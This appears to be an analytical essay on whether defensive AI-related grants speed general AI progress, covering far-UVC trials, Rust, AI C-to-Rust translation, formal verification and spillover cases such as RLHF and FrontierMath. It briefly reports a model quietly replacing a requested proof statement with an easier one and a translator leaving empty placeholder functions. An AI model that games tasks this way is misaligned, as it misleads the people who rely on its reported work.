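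*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month trial of far-UVC in 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in both common rooms and residents' rooms. The researchers didn't assign the homes at random, and the paper's listed affiliations include a lamp company, UV Medico. Because each lamp group had only one home, a single outbreak or an unusually frail group of residents could hide an effect of the lamps or be mistaken for one. One aim of the trial was to find out whether a randomized trial would be worthwhile.

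The PRiVII trial has a much stronger design. It randomly assigns areas within care facilities to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, and compares respiratory infections over three years. Neither residents nor researchers are told which areas have which lamps.

Lamps and filters protect people only in the rooms that have them, and they do little to stop infections that spread by touch rather than through the air.

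### Rust in Android

Memory-safe programming languages have better evidence behind them. The Rust compiler, the program that turns a programmer's Rust code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that could misuse memory. This check happens before the software is released, and no AI model has to monitor it afterwards.

Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites an earlier fall from 76% to 24% over six years. These shares are imperfect evidence because they would also fall if programmers made more mistakes of other kinds.

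The number of flaws per line of code is a better measure. Google had about five million lines of Rust in Android and had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of close to 1,000 for C and C++. An estimate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison may favor Rust because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

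The figures also suggest that safer software need not be slower to produce. Vander Stoep found that Google's engineers reversed medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes. Google didn't choose the language for each project at random, but many of the same engineers worked in both.

Rust doesn't prevent every security flaw. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. In the near miss, a separate protection in Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) points out that safe Rust wouldn't prevent attacks that exploit processor timing, such as Meltdown and Spectre. Safe Rust also wouldn't stop a program from misreading a malicious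 file and making a bad security decision.

### AI translation of old C code

Google's engineers mostly used Rust for new code, but the world still depends on a lot of old C. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines. Six TRACTOR teams began trying to automate this work in June 2025, and one of them, from four universities, has a $5 million award (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

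Intel's team describes its method in detail. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, use commercial language models for the translation and ordinary software for nearly everything else:

1. The software divides the C program into pieces, such as functions and data structures, and starts with those that don't depend on others.
2. It sends a model one piece, the Rust code already written for related pieces, and examples of how the old program uses the piece.
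3. The compiler checks the answer under a setting that forbids unsafe code. If the answer fails, the model tries again.
4. A temporary connector lets the new piece work with the remaining C code, and the software runs any available tests on the half-translated program.

The team tried this on 80 small projects that DARPA's evaluators had chosen because they use memory in tricky ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations passed every test for 73 projects without test feedback and for 75 with it. For GPT-5.4, the feedback raised the number from 63 to 70.

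A larger trial shows that translated code can pass the compiler's checks and still fail when run. Arvinte and Cornelius translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for tracking changes to files, and withheld its tests. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately, partly because the model had left some functions as empty placeholders, which are memory-safe but do nothing. After eight person-hours of work with an AI assistant, at a further cost of about $6.50, a standard benchmark script ran and one command's output matched the original exactly. That is encouraging, but it falls well short of showing that the whole library works.

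These efforts differ strikingly in cost. The last column of the table and the total for Intel are calculated from the published figures.

| Source of the figure | Lines of code | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for rewriting, cited by Wallach | 1 billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| IFP's budget for the Great Refactor | 100 million | $100 million | $1 |
| Model fees for Intel's first version of libgit2 | 112,000 | about $2,500 | $0.02 |

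Intel's figure covers only a first draft. IFP's figure includes choosing the libraries, testing the translations and persuading maintainers to use them, and IFP expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff. The model fees are so small that most of the remaining cost must come from checking whether translations are correct and getting people to install them.

IFP proposes that a new nonprofit translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030, and estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding one memory flaw therefore saves 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000, or $27,000. If the code has one vulnerability per 1,000 lines and 70% of them involve memory, the total saving is 70,000 × $27,000, or $1.89 billion. If attackers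 exploit only 0.05% of vulnerabilities, the saving falls to $378 million, which still exceeds the project's cost. But if, in addition, only a tenth of users install the new libraries, the saving falls to roughly $38 million and the project loses money. IFP acknowledges that critical systems often run outdated software, so adoption may matter more than the quality of the translations.

### Whether the translation work improves general models

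The translated libraries pass the removal test, but whether the project that produced them is capability-neutral depends on how the team got its translator. Intel's team paid to use existing models instead of training one, as the hospital did for its email sorting, so it contributed to AI capability only through its fees and whatever others learn from its published tools. The hypothetical C-to-Rust project would produce equally good libraries, but also a model that is better at programming.

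IFP leans toward buying general AI models rather than spending heavily on specialized translation software, because it expects general models to solve more of the problem by default. The Great Refactor therefore benefits from general AI progress but probably contributes little to it, though that would change if its staff began fine-tuning models on finished translations.

Tests are harder to keep neutral. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* says all the program's benchmarks, milestone projects and tools are public. Maintainers need open tests before they will trust a translation, but an AI developer can use the same tests as a reward signal. The program's 80 projects are too few to matter much, but Intel's automatic test writer could matter more. Using Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote tests for 68 libraries that exercised an average of 88% of each library's branches, at an average cost of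 $13.20 per library. At that price, someone could turn 10,000 small C libraries into scored programming tasks for $132,000. The leading developers can probably do this already, so Intel's publication may help smaller ones most.

Better general models could also make TRACTOR unnecessary, and Wallach himself asks whether anyone still needs it. *CRISP & CLEAR*, from Galois, a company on another TRACTOR team, argues that relying on AI alone leads to compiler errors and invented code. Intel's experience suggests that compiler errors are no longer the main obstacle, since every piece of libgit2 compiled after at most four consecutive failures. Wallach's own answer is that proving a translation equivalent to the original is harder than writing it, especially when the old program has few tests and no written specification.

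Some software owners will pay to translate their own code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how the developer of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, used AI to rewrite it in Rust because he was tired of worrying about crashes. A grant would have achieved little there, but it would achieve more for the libraries IFP has in mind, which many companies depend on and a handful of volunteers maintain.

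### Buterin on machine-checked proofs

Rust's compiler guarantees that a program handles memory safely, but not that it does what its users want. Formal verification can cover both. For decades it has been used mostly by specialists because the proofs are laborious to write, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring it into ordinary software engineering.

In the May essay *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, Buterin (2026) argues on security grounds that programmers should keep two versions of an important program. One is simple enough for people to read. The other, which AI writes in a very low-level language, is fast but nearly unreadable. AI also writes a proof that the two always behave alike. A user's computer checks the proof once and then runs only the fast version.

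This design passes the removal test at both stages, because checking the proof needs no AI either. According to Lean (2026), programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs, and a disagreement between them can expose a bug in one. Users therefore don't have to trust the model that wrote the code, or its developer.

He expects AI to favor attackers at first, as it gets better at finding flaws, and defenders later. He reasons that an important program can have a small core that controls everything else, and that AI makes it practical to prove the core correct. Less trustworthy software can run around the core with few permissions, so a flaw there does limited damage. The argument is strongest where the goal is much simpler to state than the program is to write, as in cryptography. A hospital's record system has no goal that simple,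 and a proof would protect only some of its parts.

The lean-zip library is one example of how verified software holds up under attack. Its main theorem is that any data smaller than a gigabyte comes back exactly after the library compresses and decompresses it. Testers ran the library on 105 million unusual inputs and found no memory vulnerabilities in it, but they did find a bug in the Lean software that runs it and a flaw in an unverified part that would let an attacker make the program stop working. The theorem also covers only files that the library compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file made some other way.

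Buterin reports similar failures elsewhere. Researchers found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, where its assumptions about other components were wrong or missing. A library from the verification company Cryspen gave different results on different processors because its proofs left out some of the code. An attacker may also be able to recover a secret key by measuring a chip's power use, which most proofs about software ignore. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written for Cryspen, recommends that developers state exactly what they verified and what they assumed.

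Using AI to write proofs adds another way to fail. Buterin says that a model once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. The proof checker can't detect this, so a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses what users need. A funder should budget for that reading, which will probably become a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce.

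Buterin finds that existing general models can write these proofs, so a team can follow his plan without training a model. If the team trained a better proof writer, the concern about using proof checkers as reward signals would return. His plan could also improve the C-to-Rust work. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that AI translation is already practical and that researchers now need to prove that translated programs behave like the originals. Such a proof would replace much of the testing that Intel's team found hard to do without.

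### When a defense that needs AI is worth more

A defense that keeps all its protection without AI may take years to build. Suppose a group of hospitals suffers ten break-ins a year. Rewriting their software would prevent seven a year, but the rewrite takes four years. An AI monitor would prevent five a year, starting immediately. After ten years, the monitor would have prevented 50 break-ins and the rewrite 42. The rewrite would catch up after 14 years, or after seven if AI translation cut the rewriting time to two years. The hospitals could also use the monitor while they wait for the rewrite, but a funder who insisted on a high R would not pay for it.

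Some threats have no good defense without AI. Banks don't need AI to delay large payments to new recipients, but they can't delay every payment, and a launderer's transfers look much like anyone else's. IFP also expects attackers to turn to other methods, such as deceiving staff, as memory flaws become rarer. A funder who supported only lamps, filters and safer code would leave these threats to others.

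Lamps and filters may not count as AI investment. A foundation that has promised its donors to develop AI tools doesn't keep that promise by buying ultraviolet lamps for a care home. If it has promised to protect people from the misuse of AI, the lamps may be a better purchase than another model. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in air cleaning suggests that it sees its purpose as protection. If a foundation funded only AI tools, applicants would be tempted to add AI they don't need, such as a model that adjusts the lamps. An R close to 1 would show how little that model contributes.

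## How much a defensive project adds to frontier spending

A team that does need to train a model can argue that its grant is too small to matter. Frontier developers spend so much that a few million dollars more would hardly change when more capable systems arrive, even if all of it went into general AI. The argument has some support. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that industry produced 87 of the AI models counted as notable in 2025, and universities one. Most grantees work far behind the frontier, so the models they train do not directly advance it.

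### The sums and what they count

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned $725 billion of capital spending (on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) for 2026, 77% more than the year before. The Financial Times calculated the total from the companies' first-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). The October forecasts were little changed, at $720 billion to $740 billion, with more than $515 billion already spent (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The total is only a rough guide because the companies define capital spending differently. Amazon counts cash payments, while Microsoft and Meta include some leases (*Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026*, 2026).

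The $130 million figure for defensive spending comes from Zaremba, who said the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than that amount in AI Resilience grants. It is not an annual budget, and some of the grants, such as any for air cleaning, may not involve AI models.

Later figures for the foundation are larger but less specific. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million of that, but it does not break down the total by program.

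The Paris PeaceForum also says that for every $400 the world invests in advancing AI each year, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to research on AI safety and security. In a reference note, it compares "hundreds of billions" of dollars with about $200 million. But 400 times $200 million is $80 billion. Investment of $200 billion would make the ratio 1,000 to 1, and $725 billion would make it about 3,600 to 1. The ratio also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. The Paris Peace Forum doesn't need an exact figure to argue that funders should allocate research money better, but someone who wants to show that a grant is harmless needs a more reliable one.

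### From shares of spending to hours

To turn a share of spending into time, suppose that AI progress is proportional to spending.

1. $130 million divided by $725 billion is 0.018%.
2. If spending rises by 0.018%, progress speeds up by 0.018%.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.018% of that is about 1.6 hours.

A year's progress would therefore arrive about 1.6 hours early. Zaremba says the foundation expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and disease research "in the years ahead". Over ten years, that would be $2.5 billion a year, or about 1.5% of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025. By the same calculation, spending $2.5 billion would make a year's progress arrive about 30 hours early.

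Progress probably isn't proportional to spending, because twice as many chips rarely produce twice as many discoveries. In the model of an economist at Texas A&M University, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the pace of research depends on the compute devoted to it raised to a power ε between zero and one. His main scenario sets ε at one half, so halving the compute cuts the pace by about 29% rather than 50%. If the same rule applied to spending, a grant of *G* dollars added to yearly spending of *S* dollars would save

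time saved = 1 year × [1 − (S/(S + G))^ε]

For a small grant, this is roughly ε × *G*/*S* years. If ε is one half, the 1.6 hours become 0.8 and the 30 hours become 15. Gan assumed the square root for his scenario and did not measure it, so these figures only illustrate how much diminishing returns could matter.

### Capital spending and research effort

The choice of *S* matters more than the choice of ε. Much of the $725 billion pays for data centers that run finished models or serve ordinary cloud customers. Some of it covers higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft attributes $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, about 190 times the foundation's $130 million. The total also includes only four companies' capital spending, so it leaves out researchers' salaries and what other developers spend.

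Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that rate, spending on these uses would come to about $11.9 billion a year.

The table shows the formula's results for three values of *S*. The middle row uses a purely illustrative assumption that a fifth of the four companies' capital spending supports frontier research. The last row shows how much earlier Anthropic alone would make a year's progress if the money went into its research.

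| Yearly spending (*S*) | $130 million, proportional | $130 million, square root | $2.5 billion, proportional | $2.5 billion, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $725 billion | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| $145 billion | 8 hours | 4 hours | 6 days | 3 days |
| $11.9 billion | 4 days | 2 days | 64 days | 33 days |

An applicant is likely to quote the first row. In the last row, the effect of the same $130 million is about 60 times larger, although that row covers one company instead of the whole field.

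A shortage of compute strengthens the applicant's case. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. When chips are this scarce, a hospital group that rents some for its fraud filter may leave fewer for everyone else. Its grant would then add little to total AI research in the short run, and might even take compute away from a frontier developer.

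All these calculations assume that a dollar of the grant advances general AI as much as a dollar spent at the frontier. They overstate the effect of money spent on masks, which doesn't advance general AI at all, and could greatly understate the effect of money spent on a new training method.

### Ideas and bottlenecks

Developers can copy a published method without paying for the research behind it. Suppose a $2 million defensive project finds a way to make all frontier research 1% more productive. That is equivalent to increasing spending by 1%, or $7.25 billion in the first row of the table. In the proportional calculation, a year's progress would arrive more than three and a half days early, compared with 87 seconds if we counted only the project's budget.

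A gain of 1% is a plausible assumption. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built and DeepSeek's training of R1 both greatly improved performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also cost little and had large effects. More recently, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, without reducing the company's profit margins. That figure concerns the cost of running models and may partly reflect cheaper hardware, but it suggests that large gains in efficiency were still available in 2026.

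These projects succeeded, but most find nothing that a frontier developer would adopt. A funder can allow for this by multiplying the gain by its probability. If the $2 million project has one chance in a hundred of finding its 1% improvement, the expected effect is still about 53 minutes, more than 30 times the effect estimated from its budget alone.

Suppose better methods account for half of a year's AI progress and additional hardware for the other half. A grant that only buys hardware then does about half as much as the proportional calculation implies. The other half of progress comes from ideas, whose value is hard to predict from their cost. If methods account for more than half, a project's budget is an even worse guide to its effect.

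A grant can also relieve a bottleneck. For example, a developer might need 30 days to train each experimental model and another 10 days for experts to test it. If a foundation paid $1 million for an automatic checker that did the testing in one day, each cycle would take 31 days instead of 40, and the developer could run 29% more cycles a year. Comparing budgets would not reveal this effect, because the developer was short of time rather than money. Slow checks limited DeepSeek's training of R1 in a similar way.

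The size of a grant is therefore most informative when the project buys the same things that frontier developers already buy and produces no method they would want. The hospitals' fraud filter probably meets both conditions if the team uses a standard training method. Grant size is less informative when applicants promise "a new paradigm for training agents," even if the project costs very little.

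### Many small grants

Nineteen grants of $130 million, about $2.5 billion in total, would have a combined effect of about 30 hours at 1.6 hours each. Each applicant can truthfully say their project makes almost no difference, even though the funders together make a noticeable one. Defensive spending is already growing beyond single grants. OpenAI's separate $1 billion for cyberdefense is nearly eight times the foundation's $130 million, but it shouldn't count as $1 billion of new research because The Straits Times describes it as subsidized access and support.

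Dividing a program into small grants doesn't improve it, because a smaller grant reduces the harm and the defensive benefit together. Frontier spending of $725 billion a year is about $2 billion a day, so in the proportional calculation an extra $2 billion brings progress forward by about one day. If each day of earlier AI causes $100 million of harm, each dollar granted adds about five cents of harm. If it causes $1 billion, each dollar adds about 50 cents. These figures are the same for a grant of $130,000 as for one of $130 million.

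Whether a project is worth funding depends on how the harm each dollar does compares with the losses it prevents. A fraud filter that averts $3 of losses per dollar spent would still be worth funding at either value for the harm. A filter that averts only 20 cents per dollar would not be worth funding even if it did no harm, because it returns less than it costs. Keeping a program small helps only if its first dollars do less harm relative to their benefit than later ones, for instance because a small pilot can test a defense without training a new model.

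### "Others would do it anyway"

An applicant may also argue that the work will happen with or without the grant, which is a different argument from smallness. A method that makes every frontier developer 1% more productive has a large effect on progress, but the grant may be responsible for little of that effect if one of those developers was about to discover the method. If the developer would have discovered it six months later, the grant adds only half a year of the gain, which reduces the effect from more than three and a half days of progress to a little under two.

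The moral objection is that this argument excuses too much. A bank employee who sells customer records to money launderers could say that a colleague would have sold them the same records. Most people would blame him even if he were right. Nearly anyone who contributes to a harm with many willing contributors could use the same defense, including every company in a race to build dangerous AI.

It is best to treat the claim as a prediction about consequences, not as permission. The bank employee had promised to protect the records and was selling them for a bad purpose, and his colleague's dishonesty changes neither fact. A foundation that wants to protect hospitals is in a different position. If a company will publish the same training method next month, refusing the grant leaves the hospitals exposed and barely delays general AI. The foundation should take that into account when deciding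 what to fund.

This answer won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to take part in a harmful activity even if abstaining changes nothing, and a better estimate of what others will do cannot settle that disagreement. The answer is also weaker when the project is something nobody should do, such as publishing a method for making a pathogen spread more easily, because the foundation would be doing what it hopes to prevent others from doing.

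Each funder may correctly predict that a project would go ahead without its money, but the project may still depend on funders as a group. Suppose ten foundations are considering the same training project, and each expects at least one of the others to pay for it. If they are right, no single foundation could stop the project by refusing. But if the work depends on foundation money, an agreement by all ten to refuse would stop it. Such an agreement would achieve little if a frontier company was ready to do the work with its own money.

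The claim that someone else will do the work anyway is weak evidence if it rests only on general optimism about the pace of AI. An applicant should be able to name a likely developer, point to work already under way, and estimate when it will finish. For example, a funder can check whether a company has announced a similar product for next spring.

### Offensive gains in one field

The harm a project could add in a particular field depends on its size relative to what attackers in that field spend, not relative to frontier budgets. Suppose criminals who attack hospitals spend $20 million a year developing their tools, and a foundation spends $2 million on a flaw-finding project whose results they can copy. If their progress is proportional to spending, and each dollar spent on the project helps them as much as a dollar of their own research, they make a year's progress about 33 days early.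 By the same calculation, adding $2 million to $725 billion of annual frontier spending brings general AI progress forward by 87 seconds.

The criminals' budget is invented, and the example probably simplifies how attackers improve. But two earlier cases support the same point without assuming a budget. The reversed toxicity score in Urbina and colleagues' software and the small hacking model alias3-micro both increased offensive capability without advancing the AI frontier.

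How much a defensive tool helps attackers depends more on what they can already do than on what AI companies spend. The Paris Peace Forum says that Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious software flaws in under a month, and that a year earlier only a few states and highly specialized groups could make such discoveries. A flaw-finding tool released before models could do this might have given an ordinary criminal group an ability it couldn't get otherwise. Once criminals can use comparable models, the same tool adds less, although it may still help a group that can't afford them or knows how to use only simple software.

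A defensive project may help attackers without improving a model. SecureBio's $17.2 million grant amounts to about 12 minutes of frontier progress by the proportional method, but that figure doesn't measure how much the list of gaps from SecureBio's red team would help an attacker.

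## Spread of capability through people, tools and demand

A funder can't judge a project by its budget if other people can take something from it and use it elsewhere. That can happen through four channels:

- Techniques: another team copies a method that the project developed.
- People: someone learns a skill on the project, or makes a name there, and moves to an AI developer.
- Tools: an AI developer uses something the project built, such as a set of test problems.
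- Demand: the project brings AI developers money, customers or publicity, which help them build stronger models.

An applicant who claims few spillovers is claiming that all four are small. For each one, a funder needs to know what spread and whether it would have spread anyway. The documented cases usually give much better evidence on the first question than on the second.

### Techniques: from safety research to ChatGPT

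Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began as safety research. Paul Christiano first wrote about it in 2015. He expected any simple way to align AI with human wishes to rely on people evaluating what a model does, and he wanted the basic version working before he took on harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't judge. Most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human ratings would cost too much.

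Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and his first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models looked unpromising, but in 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to work on them, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began applying it to OpenAI's own. Christiano left in early 2021. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with human feedback, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The company that had paid for the safety research also sold the product, so the method became commercial without leaking to a competitor.

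Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He argued that human feedback mattered little to revenue at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted it once it did matter. He also expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of AI progress, since they were few and weren't trying to speed it up. He thought holding the method back would only have led people to underestimate AI for longer, followed by a more abrupt catch-up. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

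Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave the strongest reply. He argued that human feedback was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also questioned whether others would have done the same work, because the only other company with its own version of the method was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

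Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and let many more people try it, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the team behind ChatGPT would have found human feedback, or something equally good, without him. But when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible.

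| Who | What the estimate covers | How much earlier advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make human feedback's share at least four to eight weeks. If each day that AI arrives earlier causes $100 million of harm, four days cause $400 million and eight weeks cause $5.6 billion. All of these figures are guesses by two well-informed people who had no way to check them.

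In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that soon began insulting its users. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot trained without human feedback was much harder to sell. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others blamed poor training data. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it.

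Christiano is probably right that somebody would have developed the method before long. His argument based on the small number of safety researchers is weaker, because thousands of people can use a technique that a handful invented. Habryka's account better explains how a modest research project could have a large effect, though his dollar figure depends on how much of ChatGPT's success came from the method.

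The case suggests asking applicants whether customers of general AI would pay for the same improvement. Human feedback made models do what users wanted, which was the point of the safety research and also made the models easy to sell. If a hospital project found a way to stop language models from inventing facts in incident reports, every AI company would want it, but few would want a filter that has learned who normally writes to whom at one hospital.

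### People: where trainees go

MATS runs a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. One of its alumni surveys, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, covers the first four programs, which ended in summer 2023, and has answers from 72 people. In 2024, 49% of respondents were employed or interning in research on keeping AI aligned or under control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

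Two more alumni chose the capabilities category but answered too late to be counted. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes all three alumni's descriptions of their jobs. Two worked on pre-training at Anthropic, one of them on alignment as well. The third was at Entrepreneur First's def/acc incubator, working on startups meant to boost AI safety, which suggests that people understood the category in different ways.

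The 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni, so about 85 people didn't answer. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capabilities work, the true share of alumni in such work would be about 11%. MATS warns that its 2025 survey, with 123 respondents, heavily overrepresents engaged and successful alumni. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruiting notice, puts the share of alumni who work directly in AI safety or security at about 80%, but it doesn't account for the rest.

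The survey's categories are a bigger problem than its response rate. Alumni on safety teams at frontier companies generally counted their work as alignment, and Christiano's team at OpenAI would have done the same. So a survey can show almost no capabilities work even while its respondents are developing the next commercially important technique. One respondent, who was about to join an Anthropic team that studies deliberately misaligned models, listed experience with the company's engineering as one of the job's benefits.

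It is harder to establish what these people would have done without MATS. Most respondents who had published alignment research said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but that is their own opinion. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their resumes, and 24 mentioned professional connections. A company building a frontier model would value the same skills and resumes. But the program can take people away from engineering. One former machine learning engineer thought their engineering skills would have improved more if they had stayed in their old job.

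A better-known case involves people who had been measuring AI progress. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, was leaving to lead a startup called Mechanize. Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went with him. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, Besiroglu announced that Mechanize would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data so that AI could eventually do all work. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor.

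Epoch AI wasn't a defensive project in the sense used here, but the case shows how close the skills can be, since people who can write tests that AI models fail can also write tasks that AI models can learn from. It doesn't show that Mechanize exists because of Epoch AI. The founders might have started a similar company without ever working there, and other companies could have sold the same training material. Three departures also can't establish how often this happens, since people who leave for unremarkable jobs don't make the news.

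### Talent that a defensive project draws away

A defensive project can also slow AI progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work, as Forethought noted, but this effect may reverse over time. Suppose a foundation pays ten engineers for three years to build fraud detectors for banks, and three of them would otherwise have worked for frontier developers. Those developers lose nine person-years of work during the grant. Afterwards, five of the ten join frontier developers, two more than would have been there without the project. After four and a half years, the extra two have made up the nine lost person-years. If they stay longer, the project has added to frontier research overall, but a funder who counted only the grant period would think it had slowed that research.

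This arithmetic treats all engineers as equally useful, which they aren't. If the three who would have gone to frontier developers were the best of the ten, the delay could outweigh the later gain. A project that hires retired bank investigators probably has little effect either way.

### A program that intends the transfer

In most of these cases, capability spread as a side effect, but one of the aims of the US program AI Forge is to move people and ideas. DARPA developed the program with the National Science Foundation to support university research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control of AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make them fail. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose, fund and manage the projects, and a nonprofit will administer the forum.

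Although all three subjects sound protective, DARPA also wants companies and federal agencies to adopt AI faster, and hopes universities, frontier developers and government will exchange more talent and ideas. It tells the developers they can "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". It also offers them a way to build credibility in national security, which could bring in customers.

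This aim is reasonable if the main danger is unreliable AI in important government systems, because a method that keeps a model from being fooled is of little use until someone builds it into one. A funder who fears faster AI progress should be more cautious, because reliability also makes a product easier to sell, as training on human feedback did. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, which shows interest but not results. Frontier companies already recruit from universities, so the program's effect would be limited to what it adds to that recruitment.

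### Tools: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure frontier models. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anyone else.

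Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the material.

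Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, and the company denied using the problems to guide o3's development. A few hundred problems would be of limited use for training compared with the millions that other mathematics systems have learned from. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a model trained on the original answers might have been rewarded for some wrong ones.

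But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. NVIDIA, for example, used existing problems to decide which stage of a model to keep. An exclusive test set gives its owner an advantage that a public one wouldn't. The Decoder reports that the verbal agreement covered training, but it is unclear whether it also covered using a test to choose between stages of a model.

OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems, so the collection may not have advanced its models much. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders, and without OpenAI's money and technical help the benchmark might have been smaller or come later. The public would then have had less independent evidence about what frontier models can do. That benefit may well have outweighed the drawbacks, but the contributors couldn't judge that because they didn't know who was paying.

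Defensive projects build similar tools when they write hacking tasks or collect examples of fraud. Developers can use scored tasks to train models as well as test them, so a funder should settle who owns the tasks and examples before work on them begins.

### Demand: what defenders pay for

OpenAI reports that NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month on OpenAI's models to help protect the alliance's networks. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Other defenders use the same models through OpenAI's Daybreak program. The EU's cyber agency, for example, found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all of them are now public.

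OpenAI doesn't disclose what NATO pays. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens a month would cost $300,000, or $3.6 million a year. At $10 per million, they would cost $36 million a year. If half of the higher amount were left after the cost of running the models, and OpenAI spent it all on research, it would add $18 million. Using the earlier illustrative figure of $145 billion a year for frontier research, that would bring a year's progress forward by about an hour.

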